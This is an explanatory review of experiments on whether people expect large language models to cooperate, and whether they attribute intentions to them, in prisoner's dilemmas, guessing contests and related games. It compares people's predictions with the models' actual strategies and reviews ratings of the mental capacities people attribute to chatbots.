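# Whether people attribute cooperative intentions to large language models, and how that shapes cooperation with them

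## The game, the partner and two kinds of belief

Economists and psychologists study cooperation by paying people to play short games in which each player's earnings depend on what both players do. By 2024, some had begun to use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as one of the players. The human player has to predict what the chatbot will do, and perhaps judge whether it intends anything by its choice, before deciding whether to cooperate.

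In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) report a recent version of the experiment, which they ran at two British university laboratories. Most participants read in the on-screen instructions that the other player was an AI chatbot running on a large language model (it was OpenAI's GPT-5.2). The participant and the chatbot then each chose A (cooperate) or B (defect) without seeing the other's choice. Each point was worth eight pence. In the table, the first number in each cell is the participant's points and the second is the partner's.

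| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Participant defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the partner cooperates, the participant earns 30 by cooperating and 37 by defecting. If the partner defects, the participant earns nothing by cooperating and 17 by defecting. Defecting earns more in both cases, and the partner faces the same payoffs. But if both defect, each earns 17, when each could have earned 30 if both had cooperated. Game theorists call the 37 the temptation payoff.

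*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the dilemma with two cars that meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. If both drivers slow down, both get through safely. A driver who expects the other to slow down can gain a few seconds by pushing on, but if both push on, both have to brake and stop.

In a one-shot game the two players meet only once, so the partner cannot later reward or punish what the participant does. A player who cares only about her own points therefore defects, no matter how sure she is that the partner will cooperate, but many people cooperate anyway.

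A repeated game keeps the same two players together over several rounds. Anwar and Georgalos gave each game an 80% chance of continuing after every round, for an average of five rounds, so a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting for good. A participant who always cooperates can expect 30 points in each of five rounds, or 150. One who always defects can expect 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the remaining four, or 105. Against this partner, always cooperating earns at least as many points on average as always defecting if the chance of another round is at least 35%. Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. But two players who each expect the other to defect every time have no reason to cooperate,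 so repeating the game makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Some experiments repeat the game but change the partner every round, which makes each round similar to a one-shot game. In the human data that *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses as its benchmark, people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when their partners changed.

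In the trust game, only the first player has to guess whether the other will cooperate. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used a version in which the first player can either end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. She knows that the first player has already cooperated, so if she takes the 100, it can't be because she expected her partner not to cooperate.

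### Three beliefs about the partner

"I trusted the chatbot" could mean at least three things. One is an expectation of cooperation, which is an estimate of how likely the partner is to choose A. Another is an expectation of reciprocity, which is a belief that the partner will answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The third is an attribution of intention, which is a judgement that the partner acts on purpose and chose A because it meant to help. The first two are forecasts, and a record of play will show whether they were right, but it can't show whether the partner meant to help.

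A person can expect reciprocity without seeing goodwill. Someone who puts the right coins in a vending machine is nearly certain that a chocolate bar will drop, and equally certain that nothing will drop without coins, but she does not think the machine wishes her well. A drinking fountain gives water to everyone, whatever they did a minute ago, so she can count on the water without expecting reciprocity or seeing goodwill. She can also believe that a friend sincerely intends to arrive at eight, yet expect him at nine because he has a long record of arriving then. Expecting reciprocity can also mean expecting defection, as when a player has just defected against a tit-for-tat partner.

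These beliefs lead to different play. Two participants might both be 90% sure that the chatbot will cooperate in the first round of a repeated game. One thinks it will keep cooperating whatever she does, so if she wants money she should defect every time and collect 37 a round. The other thinks it will respond in kind, so she does better to cooperate. If researchers asked only about the first move, the two would appear to hold the same belief. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma their disagreement would make no difference, because the partner chooses before seeing their move. Intention also matters apart from prediction, because people often return a kindness only if they think somebody meant it as one.

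Such beliefs draw on what psychologists call theory of mind, the everyday ability to work out what other people think, want and feel. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a counterpart, "Theory of Machine", which is people's beliefs about how an intelligent system works, what information it uses, what it can do and how it will probably behave. People may mix up the two when the machine talks, because they normally learn about each other's minds through conversation. Someone playing against a chatbot can draw on either, treating it like a person or like a vending machine, and we can't tell which from their choice between A and B.

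### How researchers measure the beliefs

The direct method is to ask for a prediction. Karpus and colleagues had each participant predict the partner's move and rate their confidence from 50% (a random guess) to 100% (certain). In the prisoner's dilemma, half of the participants chose their own move first and half predicted first. This was a sensible precaution, because a person who has just predicted cooperation may feel awkward about defecting.

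Economists prefer to pay for accurate predictions because they think an unpaid answer can be careless or convenient. A participant who means to defect, for example, can give whichever answer makes her feel better about it. In these experiments, only predictions about people were paid. In the two studies by Karpus and colleagues, the bonus depended on the points from the game, so participants earned nothing for guessing the machine's move correctly. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, did pay for accuracy, but they asked how often the other participants had cooperated. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, used a number-guessing contest won by whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average guess. To show what they expected from one another, students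 each spread 17 tokens, one for every other person in the session, over the range of possible numbers. For what the students expected from ChatGPT and Claude, the researchers relied on written explanations.

Rating scales come closer to measuring whether people attribute intentions to their partners. After ten rounds of play, Wang and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that their partners had various qualities. Some questions covered agency (the capacity to act and take responsibility for one's actions) and experience (the capacity to feel), and others covered whether the partners were trustworthy, likable, fair, intelligent and cooperative. But a high score for "cooperative" is ambiguous, since it can mean that the partner usually chose A or that it seemed well disposed. Because participants gave the ratings after the game, their answers also mix what they believed at the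 start with what they had just seen.

Small changes in the wording of a survey can greatly affect its results. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an earlier survey in which 299 people rated statements from 0 (definitely disagree) to 100 (definitely agree). The statement that machines need or desire money averaged 25.8, while the statement that machines behave as if they desire money, because someone programmed them that way, averaged 64.6. Using only one of these statements would have given a rather misleading picture of whether people think machines want things.

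Interviews and open questions let participants use their own words. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) studied 22 people who chatted with a human-like chatbot called Day and found that half had tested it systematically. One told Day "I love you" to see whether it had the same traits as a human. Another tested its memory while doubting that it had one. No money was at stake, and people's accounts of their own reasons are not always reliable. But without those accounts, "I love you" would have looked like affection in a transcript, and numbers alone would not have shown that it was a test.

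Researchers can also infer strategies from the choices players make, as Anwar and Georgalos did instead of asking participants what they believed. They assumed that each participant followed one of six strategies, including always defecting, always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, with occasional mistakes. They then calculated which mix of strategies in the population would make the observed choices most likely. The method works well when cooperation breaks down, because the strategies then call for different moves. When both players cooperate throughout, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation produce identical choices, so the method cannot tell them apart. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that this happened often in the games with conversation, and they name asking people for their beliefs as the natural next step.

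Von Schenk and colleagues used the reciprocity game to study reactions to kindness. A first player either takes a fixed split of the money or lets the second player choose between two other splits. Letting the second player choose is kind if the fixed split would have given the first player more and the second player less than either alternative, and unkind if the reverse is true. Other participants chose between the same pairs of splits without a first move. If people are more generous after a kind move than with no first move, they are responding to what the partner did as well as to the amounts of money. When the partner is a machine, such generosity is about the strongest evidence that play can give that people treat its move as a favour, but it doesn't show whether they would say the machine meant it.

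### Who or what the partner is

Participants have seen the label "AI" used for very different kinds of partner. The oldest are fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat. Anatol Rapoport submitted it to a tournament of computer strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s, and it won. Later programs learn from the other player's moves during the game, and some can send simple messages.

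Other machine partners are based on data about how people play. Karpus and colleagues first measured how often people cooperated with people, then had the machine cooperate at random with the same probability. In their American prisoner's dilemma, the "AI agent" therefore had a 49% chance of cooperating. Participants read that developers were making it "sensitive to outcomes of its decisions", as humans are, and aware that the result also depended on the participant's choice. Von Schenk and colleagues used a more elaborate program, which had learned to predict people's choices from their age, education and similar facts and then played as an invented person. Such partners are useful for comparing how people treat humans and machines, because the machine behaves much as people do and only the label differs. However, experiments with them cannot show how people respond to the way a language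 model itself plays, or to what it says.

Language models playing live can show both. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, GPT-5.2 chose its moves during the session, given the history of the game and any conversation, and started afresh for each new game. Wang and colleagues gave their models one of three characters, selfish, cooperative or fair, and told participants that they were playing with machines. In another version, they withheld that information without lying about it. Barak and Costa-Gomes gave the contest's instructions to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both of which answered 50, and set those answers against the students' guesses. Their participants therefore faced real language model choices that could not respond to anything. The models in these studies are several generations apart, and what people believe about "ChatGPT" has presumably changed since the earlier ones.

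Finally, researchers can give the partner a false label. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 people each played three 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against language models. The researchers introduced one opponent as a human, one as a rule-based AI and one as a language model. Other researchers have told pairs of humans that each was playing a machine. If participants believe the label, the deception isolates its effect. Without deception, a person who cooperates less with a chatbot may be reacting to the word "chatbot" or to what the chatbot did in the previous round.

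### The machine penalty

The machine penalty is the amount by which people cooperate less with a machine than with a human in the same game. In 2021, before language models served as partners, Karpus and colleagues found that 49% of their American participants cooperated with a human in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and 36% with a machine, a penalty of 13 percentage points. An earlier review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, summarised in *The art of compensation*, also found that people acted more selfishly towards artificial players and tried to exploit them.

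Measuring a penalty requires human pairs playing under the same conditions, which not every experiment includes. Anwar and Georgalos had human pairs talk before every round but ran no human pairs without conversation, so their own data allow a comparison only for the game with conversation.

Karpus and colleagues set out two possible causes of the penalty in 2021. People might cooperate less because they expect the machine to defect and want to protect themselves. Or they might expect it to cooperate just as a human would and defect anyway, which is exploitation. Both lead participants to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so researchers can't tell them apart from the size of the penalty alone. They must also measure what participants expected the machine to do.

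## What people expect a language model to do, and whether they are right

Karpus and colleagues found in 2021 that people expected about as much cooperation from a machine as from another person, but their participants had never used ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the following year. In April 2024, Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 university students play the number-guessing contest against other students and then against ChatGPT and Claude, to see whether they would play differently.

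### A guessing contest against two chatbots

Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100. Whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins £3, and players who tie split the prize. Economists call this a p-beauty contest, where p is the fraction (here two thirds). The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 67, and choosing a higher number makes little sense. If nobody chooses a number above 67, the target can't exceed 44. After 11 steps of this reasoning, only zero remains. Zero is the contest's Nash equilibrium, which means that if all three players choose it, none can gain by switching.

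Zero can lose against players who stop reasoning earlier. If one player chooses zero and the other two choose 20 and 60, the target is about 18, and 20 wins. The best number therefore depends on what a player expects the others to choose, and choosing zero suggests that she expects very low numbers from them.

Each student faced both kinds of opponent (a within-subject design), so Barak and Costa-Gomes could compare the same person's choices. The students first played six versions of the contest against one another, in random order, and predicted one another's choices. Then they read that their two opponents were ChatGPT and Claude, and chose again. They saw no results until the end of the session, so they couldn't adjust to what the models had done.

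The students chose 29 on average against one another and 23 against the models. Half of them chose lower numbers against the models, by an average of 18, while 38% chose higher ones, by an average of 7. Much of the shift came from students who chose zero, which three did against people and 11 did against the models. Without the zeros, the averages were 30.5 against people and 27.2 against the models.

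The order of the tasks complicates this result, because everyone played against people first and some students may have worked out the logic of the game along the way. In one of the four sessions, the three-player contest against people came first, before the students had any practice. Without that session, the gap between the averages shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. The number of students choosing zero still rises from three to nine, though this also falls just short of significance (p = 0.066). The shift to zero is therefore the more robust finding, but it is based on only a few students.

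Many of them were good at this sort of reasoning. Barak and Costa-Gomes classified students as strong reasoners if they had chosen zero in a two-player contest (where the lower number always wins, so zero can't lose), found the best answer when they knew their opponents' numbers, and made choices that fitted their predictions about other students. About 36% of these strong reasoners chose zero against the models, compared with 10% of the rest (again p = 0.066). The size of this difference is uncertain because the paper classifies 12 students as strong reasoners but compares 17 with 55 in the statistical test.

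The students who expected the models to choose zero were wrong, because both models chose 50. The mistake didn't lose them any money, since any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. A student who chose zero made the target about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50, so she won the whole £3 instead of the third she had expected.

### Reasoning ability or goodwill

Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six wrote that the models could reason their way to it, for instance through familiarity with similar tasks. Four wrote about cooperation, and expected the models to choose zero because three players who all choose it would share the prize.

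The researchers had not expected the second answer, since cooperation creates no extra money in this game, where the prize is £3 whoever wins. Three players who all choose 25 would also share the prize equally, but any one of them could take all of it by dropping to 20. If all three choose zero, nobody can undercut the others, so the four students had picked the only number at which sharing is stable.

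Choosing zero doesn't show whether a student attributed intentions to the models. A student who expects both models to choose zero has to choose it too to get a share of the prize, whether she thinks they calculated the number, found it in a textbook or wanted everyone to have a pound. The six students who mentioned reasoning based their predictions on the models' competence. The four who mentioned cooperation came closer to attributing an aim, because a player might want to share a prize. But a person could also write "it will cooperate" about a program that she thinks its developers trained to be agreeable. Asking whether the models would pass up a chance to win the whole £3 would have helped to distinguish these beliefs. Barak and Costa-Gomes didn't ask this, and unpaid explanations from four students can't settle it.

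The two reasons lead to the same number only because of how this contest works. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a partner that reasons well and cares only about its own points defects, while a cooperative partner cooperates. Someone who thinks a chatbot is both clever and cooperative has to decide which quality will determine its choice. Three of the four students who mentioned cooperation were strong reasoners, so this combination of beliefs isn't just a sign of confusion about the game.

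### Paid predictions about the prisoner's dilemma

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested how well people predict a chatbot's choices. In January 2025, 300 Americans recruited online first made nine decisions of their own, including a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another participant. In that game, players earned 80 tokens each if both cooperated and 70 each if both defected, while a lone defector earned 90 and a lone cooperator 60. The participants then read that an AI chatbot had faced the same decisions thousands of times on behalf of a human user, and they predicted its average choice. A prediction within 10% of the right answer earned 100 tokens, or ten cents. The chatbot was GPT-4o, although the participants didn't know which model it was.

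In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices instead. The table compares three of the decisions. In the dictator game, a player decides how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger.

| | Predicted for the chatbot | GPT-4o's choice | Predicted for people | People's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rate** | 51% | 10% | 56% | 55% |
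| **Guessing contest, average number** | 49 | 24 | 49 | 49 |
| **Dictator game, tokens given away** | 32 | 49 | 24 | 20 |

Participants predicted people's choices fairly accurately but were far off about GPT-4o, missing by 41 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma. They expected too much cooperation from the chatbot in that game, but when it could give something away, they expected it to give much less than it did. In both games, their average prediction about the chatbot was close to what people chose, a tendency He and colleagues call anthropomorphic projection. On their scale, 0 means that the average prediction matched human choices exactly and 1 means that it matched the chatbot's. The prisoner's dilemma scores 0.13, and none of the nine decisions scores above 0.21.

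Taken alone, the average prediction of 51% in the prisoner's dilemma could simply reflect uncertainty, since a person with no idea what a chatbot will do might well say 50%. The prediction of 49 in the guessing contest has the same problem, because it is near the middle of the range. The dictator game is more informative because the average prediction, 32 tokens, was well below the midpoint and close to the 27 that the January participants gave away themselves.

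People also tended to predict that a partner would do what they themselves would do. Participants who cooperated predicted a cooperation rate for the chatbot about 15 points higher than defectors did, and the gap was about 22 points for predictions about other people. When an experiment finds more cooperation among people who expect cooperation, the expectation may have led to the choice, but a cooperative person may also just assume that her partner, human or machine, is like her.

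The study provides limited evidence about chatbots as partners. Participants predicted what a chatbot would choose for somebody else, and never played against it. He and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Still, the error is large enough to matter. With these payoffs, someone who cooperated with a partner she thought had a 51% chance of cooperating would expect to earn about 70 tokens, but against GPT-4o she would have earned about 62.

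Some students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's study expected sophisticated play from ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, but neither model played that way. The online participants in the guessing contest expected no more sophistication from a chatbot than from a person, and GPT-4o chose 24. Although the two groups differ in several ways, neither had an accurate picture of the models it faced.

People also predict their partners' behaviour better in repeated games when those partners are human. The economist Gill found that people's initial beliefs about one another's strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma matched actual behaviour quite well, and became more accurate as they played.

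### How language models open and finish a game

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested how each model responds to every possible outcome of the previous round. They called the moves L and R, so the prompt did not contain the words "cooperate" and "defect". They described the previous round, asked for the next move, and repeated each question 50 times. The table shows how many times each model cooperated.

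| Model | First round | After the partner alone defected | After the model alone defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 41 | 0 | 1 |
| **GPT-4o** | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-5** | 50 | 0 | 27 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 50 | 13 | 49 |

All five models always cooperated after a round in which both players had cooperated. Someone who expects a language model to cooperate at the start of a repeated game, and to keep cooperating as long as she does, would have been right about nearly all of this behavior. GPT-5.2 also opened with cooperation against the British participants in Anwar and Georgalos's study.

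GPT-4o cooperated in all 50 first rounds for Pal and colleagues, but in only about 10% of one-shot games for He and colleagues. The difference may be due to the game, because a one-shot partner can't retaliate, or to the prompt. He and colleagues told the model to follow the instructions of a busy user who might receive tokens depending on the answer. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all switched to defecting almost every time, even though the game was still repeated. With "Be a saint", four of the five models cooperated unconditionally.

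The last round is a good test of whether a model cooperates only to keep its partner cooperating. A player who cares only about points should defect in a round she knows is the last, since nobody can punish her afterwards. Pal and colleagues had the five models play one another for ten rounds and announced the number in advance. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, while the other four models cooperated in every round.

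Newer models also differ in the final round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on a large set of games, most of them ten rounds long. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games up to round nine and in none at round ten. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20% of final rounds, according to earlier research that Affonso cites. Someone who expected the models to act as people do in the final round would therefore expect too little cooperation from Claude and too much from Gemini, and the first nine rounds might not have warned her.

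### What happens after a defection

Language models probably surprise people most when cooperation breaks down. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) paired GPT-4 with a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the others. It remained just as reluctant to return to cooperation when Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, the currency, the cover story and the number of rounds.

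GPT-4's continued defection after its partner defected once is usually called unforgiving, but it also earned GPT-4 more points. In each round of this game, two cooperators earned 8 points each, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10. GPT-4 collected 90 points by defecting nine times against a partner that kept cooperating, whereas ten rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned it 80. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, including the first, which looks more like taking advantage of a predictable partner than like retaliation. But when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating after the defection, as people do when given the same information.

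The table from Pal and colleagues shows how their five models would respond if a person defected once after mutual cooperation and then went back to cooperating. Every model except Llama always defects in the next round. Claude Sonnet 4 then returns to cooperation, so the person loses one round. GPT-4o defects for the rest of the game, whatever the person does. Gemini 2.5 Pro also defects almost every time as long as the person cooperates, but after a round in which both players defect, it cooperates in 21 of 50 cases. Few people would guess that defecting again works better against Gemini than cooperating.

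Even Claude Sonnet 4 was less lenient when the prompt described the last two rounds instead of one. If its partner had defected against it two rounds earlier, the model defected even though both players had cooperated since. Later models in Affonso's tests also cooperated much less after a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent had defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 84% and 0.3%.

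Language models punish defection, as people do, but for longer and more mechanically. Anwar and Georgalos found that GPT-5.2 punished for longer than their human participants did. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared models with people in the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors. The models followed human rules of thumb, such as changing their move after a bad result, but applied them more rigidly and adapted less when the situation changed.

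What people expect on this point is less clear, because the paid predictions concern a single move. The nearest evidence comes from the interviews in *When Trust Collides*, whose participants faced language models under different labels. They described the supposed rule-based AI as predictable. They took more care over their decisions against the opponent they knew was a language model, because they thought it could pick up on their behaviour and adjust to it. One wanted to "leave a good impression". These participants expected reciprocity, which is correct for most of the models above. But with GPT-4o or GPT-4, a later good impression often can't make up for a bad one. If people assume that a chatbot will behave as a person would, as they seem to do for single moves, they will tend to underestimate how much they can lose by defecting once.

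### Why one expectation can't fit every model

The models discussed so far tended to cooperate first, but that tendency does not hold across a wider range of models. In Affonso's tests, cooperation rates ran from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of this gap may come from the choice of opponents, because the small models played mainly against one another and the large ones only against fixed programs. But the rates also differ widely within each group, and they change from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3.

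The 25 models were much more alike in coordination and in the depth of their strategic reasoning than in how cooperative they were. People can therefore generalize more safely from one model to another about reasoning than about cooperativeness. A student who has seen one chatbot solve hard problems can reasonably expect the next one to solve them too, but she can infer rather little about whether it will cooperate with her from the fact that the first one did.

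Models can also cooperate more than people do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, several open-source models cooperated in more than 80% of decisions with changing partners, compared with 28.5% for humans. Anyone who expected these models to play like humans would have greatly underestimated how often they cooperate.

Small changes in wording can affect cooperation as much as the choice of model. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the larger models cooperated nearly every time when the options were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", whatever the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the options "Circle" and "Square" and changed nothing else, all four models switched to an erratic mixture of the two moves. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*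 (2026), researchers told models to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral and had them write strategies for the game. When two of Claude 4.6's neutral strategies played each other, they always cooperated, while two of its aggressive ones never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies still cooperated with each other 41% of the time.

Older studies contradict one another in similar ways. In *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*, Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. They asked each model 200 times what it would do in either role, and compared the answers with those of people in an earlier experiment. As first player, GPT-4 cooperated in 88% of cases, people in 57% and GPT-3.5 in 24%. As second player, GPT-4 chose in 64% of cases to cooperate whatever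 the first player did, compared with 9% of people. In the ten-round game of Akata and colleagues, however, GPT-4 never cooperated again after one defection.

The models' own forecasts were also inaccurate. When Bauer and colleagues asked them how likely a human second player was to cooperate, both models gave higher estimates than the human participants had.

In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) found that models of roughly the same period differed in how much they cooperated. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play against opponents that defected at random with varying frequency. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people and did not retaliate against most defections as long as the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. All three rarely defected first, according to the paper's 2024 version.

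A participant in an experiment usually knows only that her partner is an AI chatbot, or at most its brand name. She doesn't see the prompt, so she can't tell whether the researchers told the model to be fair or to win, or what names they gave it for the two moves. In a one-shot game she has to decide with only this information. In a repeated game she can learn from earlier rounds, but as long as both players cooperate, she won't find out how the model responds to a defection.

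## Whether people see intentions and a mind in a language model

Someone who could predict everything a chatbot does might still want to know why it does it. If a colleague spills coffee on your laptop, the damage is the same whether he tripped or did it on purpose, but you will treat him differently afterwards. Similarly, people playing games reward a partner who meant well and punish one who meant harm, even when this costs them money. Economists call this intention-based reciprocity. Whether it extends to a language model depends on whether people think the model has intentions.

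### Why intentions matter between people

The economist Matthew Rabin gave the idea a mathematical form in 1993. His model measures the kindness of a move by comparing what it gives the other player with what the mover could have given her. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, each player gets 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the other player gets 0. A partner who expects the participant to cooperate can therefore give her either 30 points or none. The kindness score is the number of points she gets minus the midpoint of 15, divided by the full range of 30, so cooperating scores +½ and defecting scores −½.

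In Rabin's model the participant cares about more than her points. She tries to maximise

points + k × partner's kindness × (1 + her own kindness),

where k is the weight she puts on fairness, measured in points. If she believes that the partner is cooperating, she gets 30 + 0.75k from cooperating and 37 + 0.25k from defecting, so she cooperates if k is above 14. If she believes that the partner is defecting, she gets −0.75k from cooperating and 17 − 0.25k from defecting, so she defects however large k is.

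A player who thinks her partner is cooperating out of kindness has a reason to cooperate in return, even in a one-shot game. If she thinks the partner's move is random, she has no kindness to return and only the points to consider, and she earns more points by defecting. Two people who are equally sure that the partner will cooperate, and who care equally about fairness, can therefore make different choices because only one of them sees the cooperation as deliberate.

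The psychologist Sally Blount tested this in 1995 with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the split, both get nothing. Blount asked people for the smallest share they would accept. They wanted $2.91 on average when the proposer was a person who would keep the rest, but only $1.20 when the split came from a random draw. They still turned down some random splits, so they also disliked the inequality itself. When an uninvolved third person chose the split, the average was $2.08. This last case is relevant to chatbots, which may choose on purpose but have no obvious use for the money.

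How mean an offer seems also depends on what else the proposer could have offered. In 2003, the economists Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher gave proposers a choice of only two splits, one of which was always eight points for the proposer and two for the other player. When the alternative was five each, 44% of players rejected the eight-two split, but only 9% did when the alternative was ten for the proposer and nothing for the other player.

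In 2008, Falk and his colleagues tested reactions to kindness and harm in a two-player game. Both players started with 12 points. The first could take up to six points from the second or give her up to six, and the experimenters tripled any gift. The second player could then spend her own points to reward the first or to reduce his earnings. In one version the first player chose his move, and in the other a dice roll determined it. With dice, 30% of second players neither rewarded nor punished any move, but none did so when the first player chose.

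Experimenters have often used a computer in place of dice, assuming that nobody credits a computer with good or bad intentions. Research outside economics gives this some support. According to Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, in *Why people judge humans differently from machines?*, people tend to judge humans by their perceived intentions and artificial intelligence by the consequences of its actions. The assumption is less safe for a language model, because it can explain its choices in fluent English and participants have probably used one for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

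### How much mind people attribute to language models

Psychologists usually measure whether people see a mind in something by asking them to rate many beings on many capacities. In the 2007 study that established agency and experience as the two main dimensions of these ratings, people rated a social robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, but about the same as a dead person on experience. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarises later research in which ChatGPT also scored higher on agency than on experience. People rated ChatGPT higher on both after reading three short prompts and its replies.

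Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, had 529 people compare ChatGPT with other beings. They rated it above infants, animals and robots, but not above adults, on a dimension Stone calls Thinking. On Experience, which concerns the capacity to feel, they rated it below everything except robots.

Neither dimension directly measures intentions. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, because their questionnaire included "having intentions" among its 40 capacities. In November 2024, they assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three shared an introduction, an ending and an explanation of how language models learn from data. One then explained how the models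 produce text, another described the tasks they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions with agency and intentions. All participants rated how far language models have each capacity, from 1 to 7.

Chen and colleagues grouped the capacities according to which ones people tended to rate alike. The table shows the average ratings.

| Group of capacities | After the companion video | All other participants |
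|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive (such as reasoning and remembering)** | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| **Emotional (such as having intentions and free will)** | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| **Physiological** | 1.14 | 1.12 |

"Having intentions" fell into the emotional group, together with holding beliefs and being self-aware. Participants readily accepted that a language model can reason, but they apparently treated intending something as part of an inner life, and they mostly denied that the model has one. This is a little surprising, because agency is supposed to be the capacity to plan and act, and a plan seems to involve an intention.

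The companion video raised the average for the group of emotional capacities by about half a point, which still left it near the bottom of the scale. The average covers the whole group, so the effect on intentions alone may have been larger or smaller. Participants may have repeated what the video told them. Chen and colleagues checked this by leaving out the five capacities that the video mentioned, and the remaining 35 still showed the effect.

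In August 2025, they repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and a shorter list of capacities, which included intentions, free will, thoughts, beliefs and self-awareness. The companion video had much the same effect as before. Across all participants, the average rating for those five capacities was 2.19, almost the same as the 2.14 nine months earlier, so people still doubted that the models had an inner life. The average for the cognitive items fell from 5.58 to 5.22 over the same period.

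Stone also tried to influence people's ratings with news stories that used either human or computational metaphors, and found no effect. A metaphor in a news story is less persuasive than a video arguing that chatbots can be companions, which may explain the difference. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, had already found that what people hear about an AI beforehand can make it seem more trustworthy and empathetic. MIT News reported their warning that someone could use such statements to deceive people about an AI's motives.

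This concern also applies to experiments on cooperation, because their instructions introduce the partner too. For example, Karpus and colleagues described their machine as sensitive to the results of its decisions, which may have encouraged people to see more of a mind in it than if it had been described as "a computer program".

### Whether a more mindful machine gets more trust

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 Americans rated ChatGPT on 20 mental states, from 1 to 100. The ten related to intelligence, such as planning, deciding and memory, averaged 59, while the ten related to experience, such as happiness, guilt and resentment, averaged 12. On a separate question, 57% gave ChatGPT at least some chance of being conscious, down from about two thirds in Colombatto and Fleming's survey a year earlier.

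The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their own. These choices came from earlier human participants, who were right about 62% of the time, no more often than the people they were advising. When the advice contradicted their first answer, people switched 58% of the time.

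People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent changed their answers to follow its advice considerably more often. Those who thought it more capable of experience, such as feeling emotions, did so slightly less often after controlling for intelligence ratings. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that this may be because people regard an emotional adviser as volatile or biased. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more willing to take its advice.

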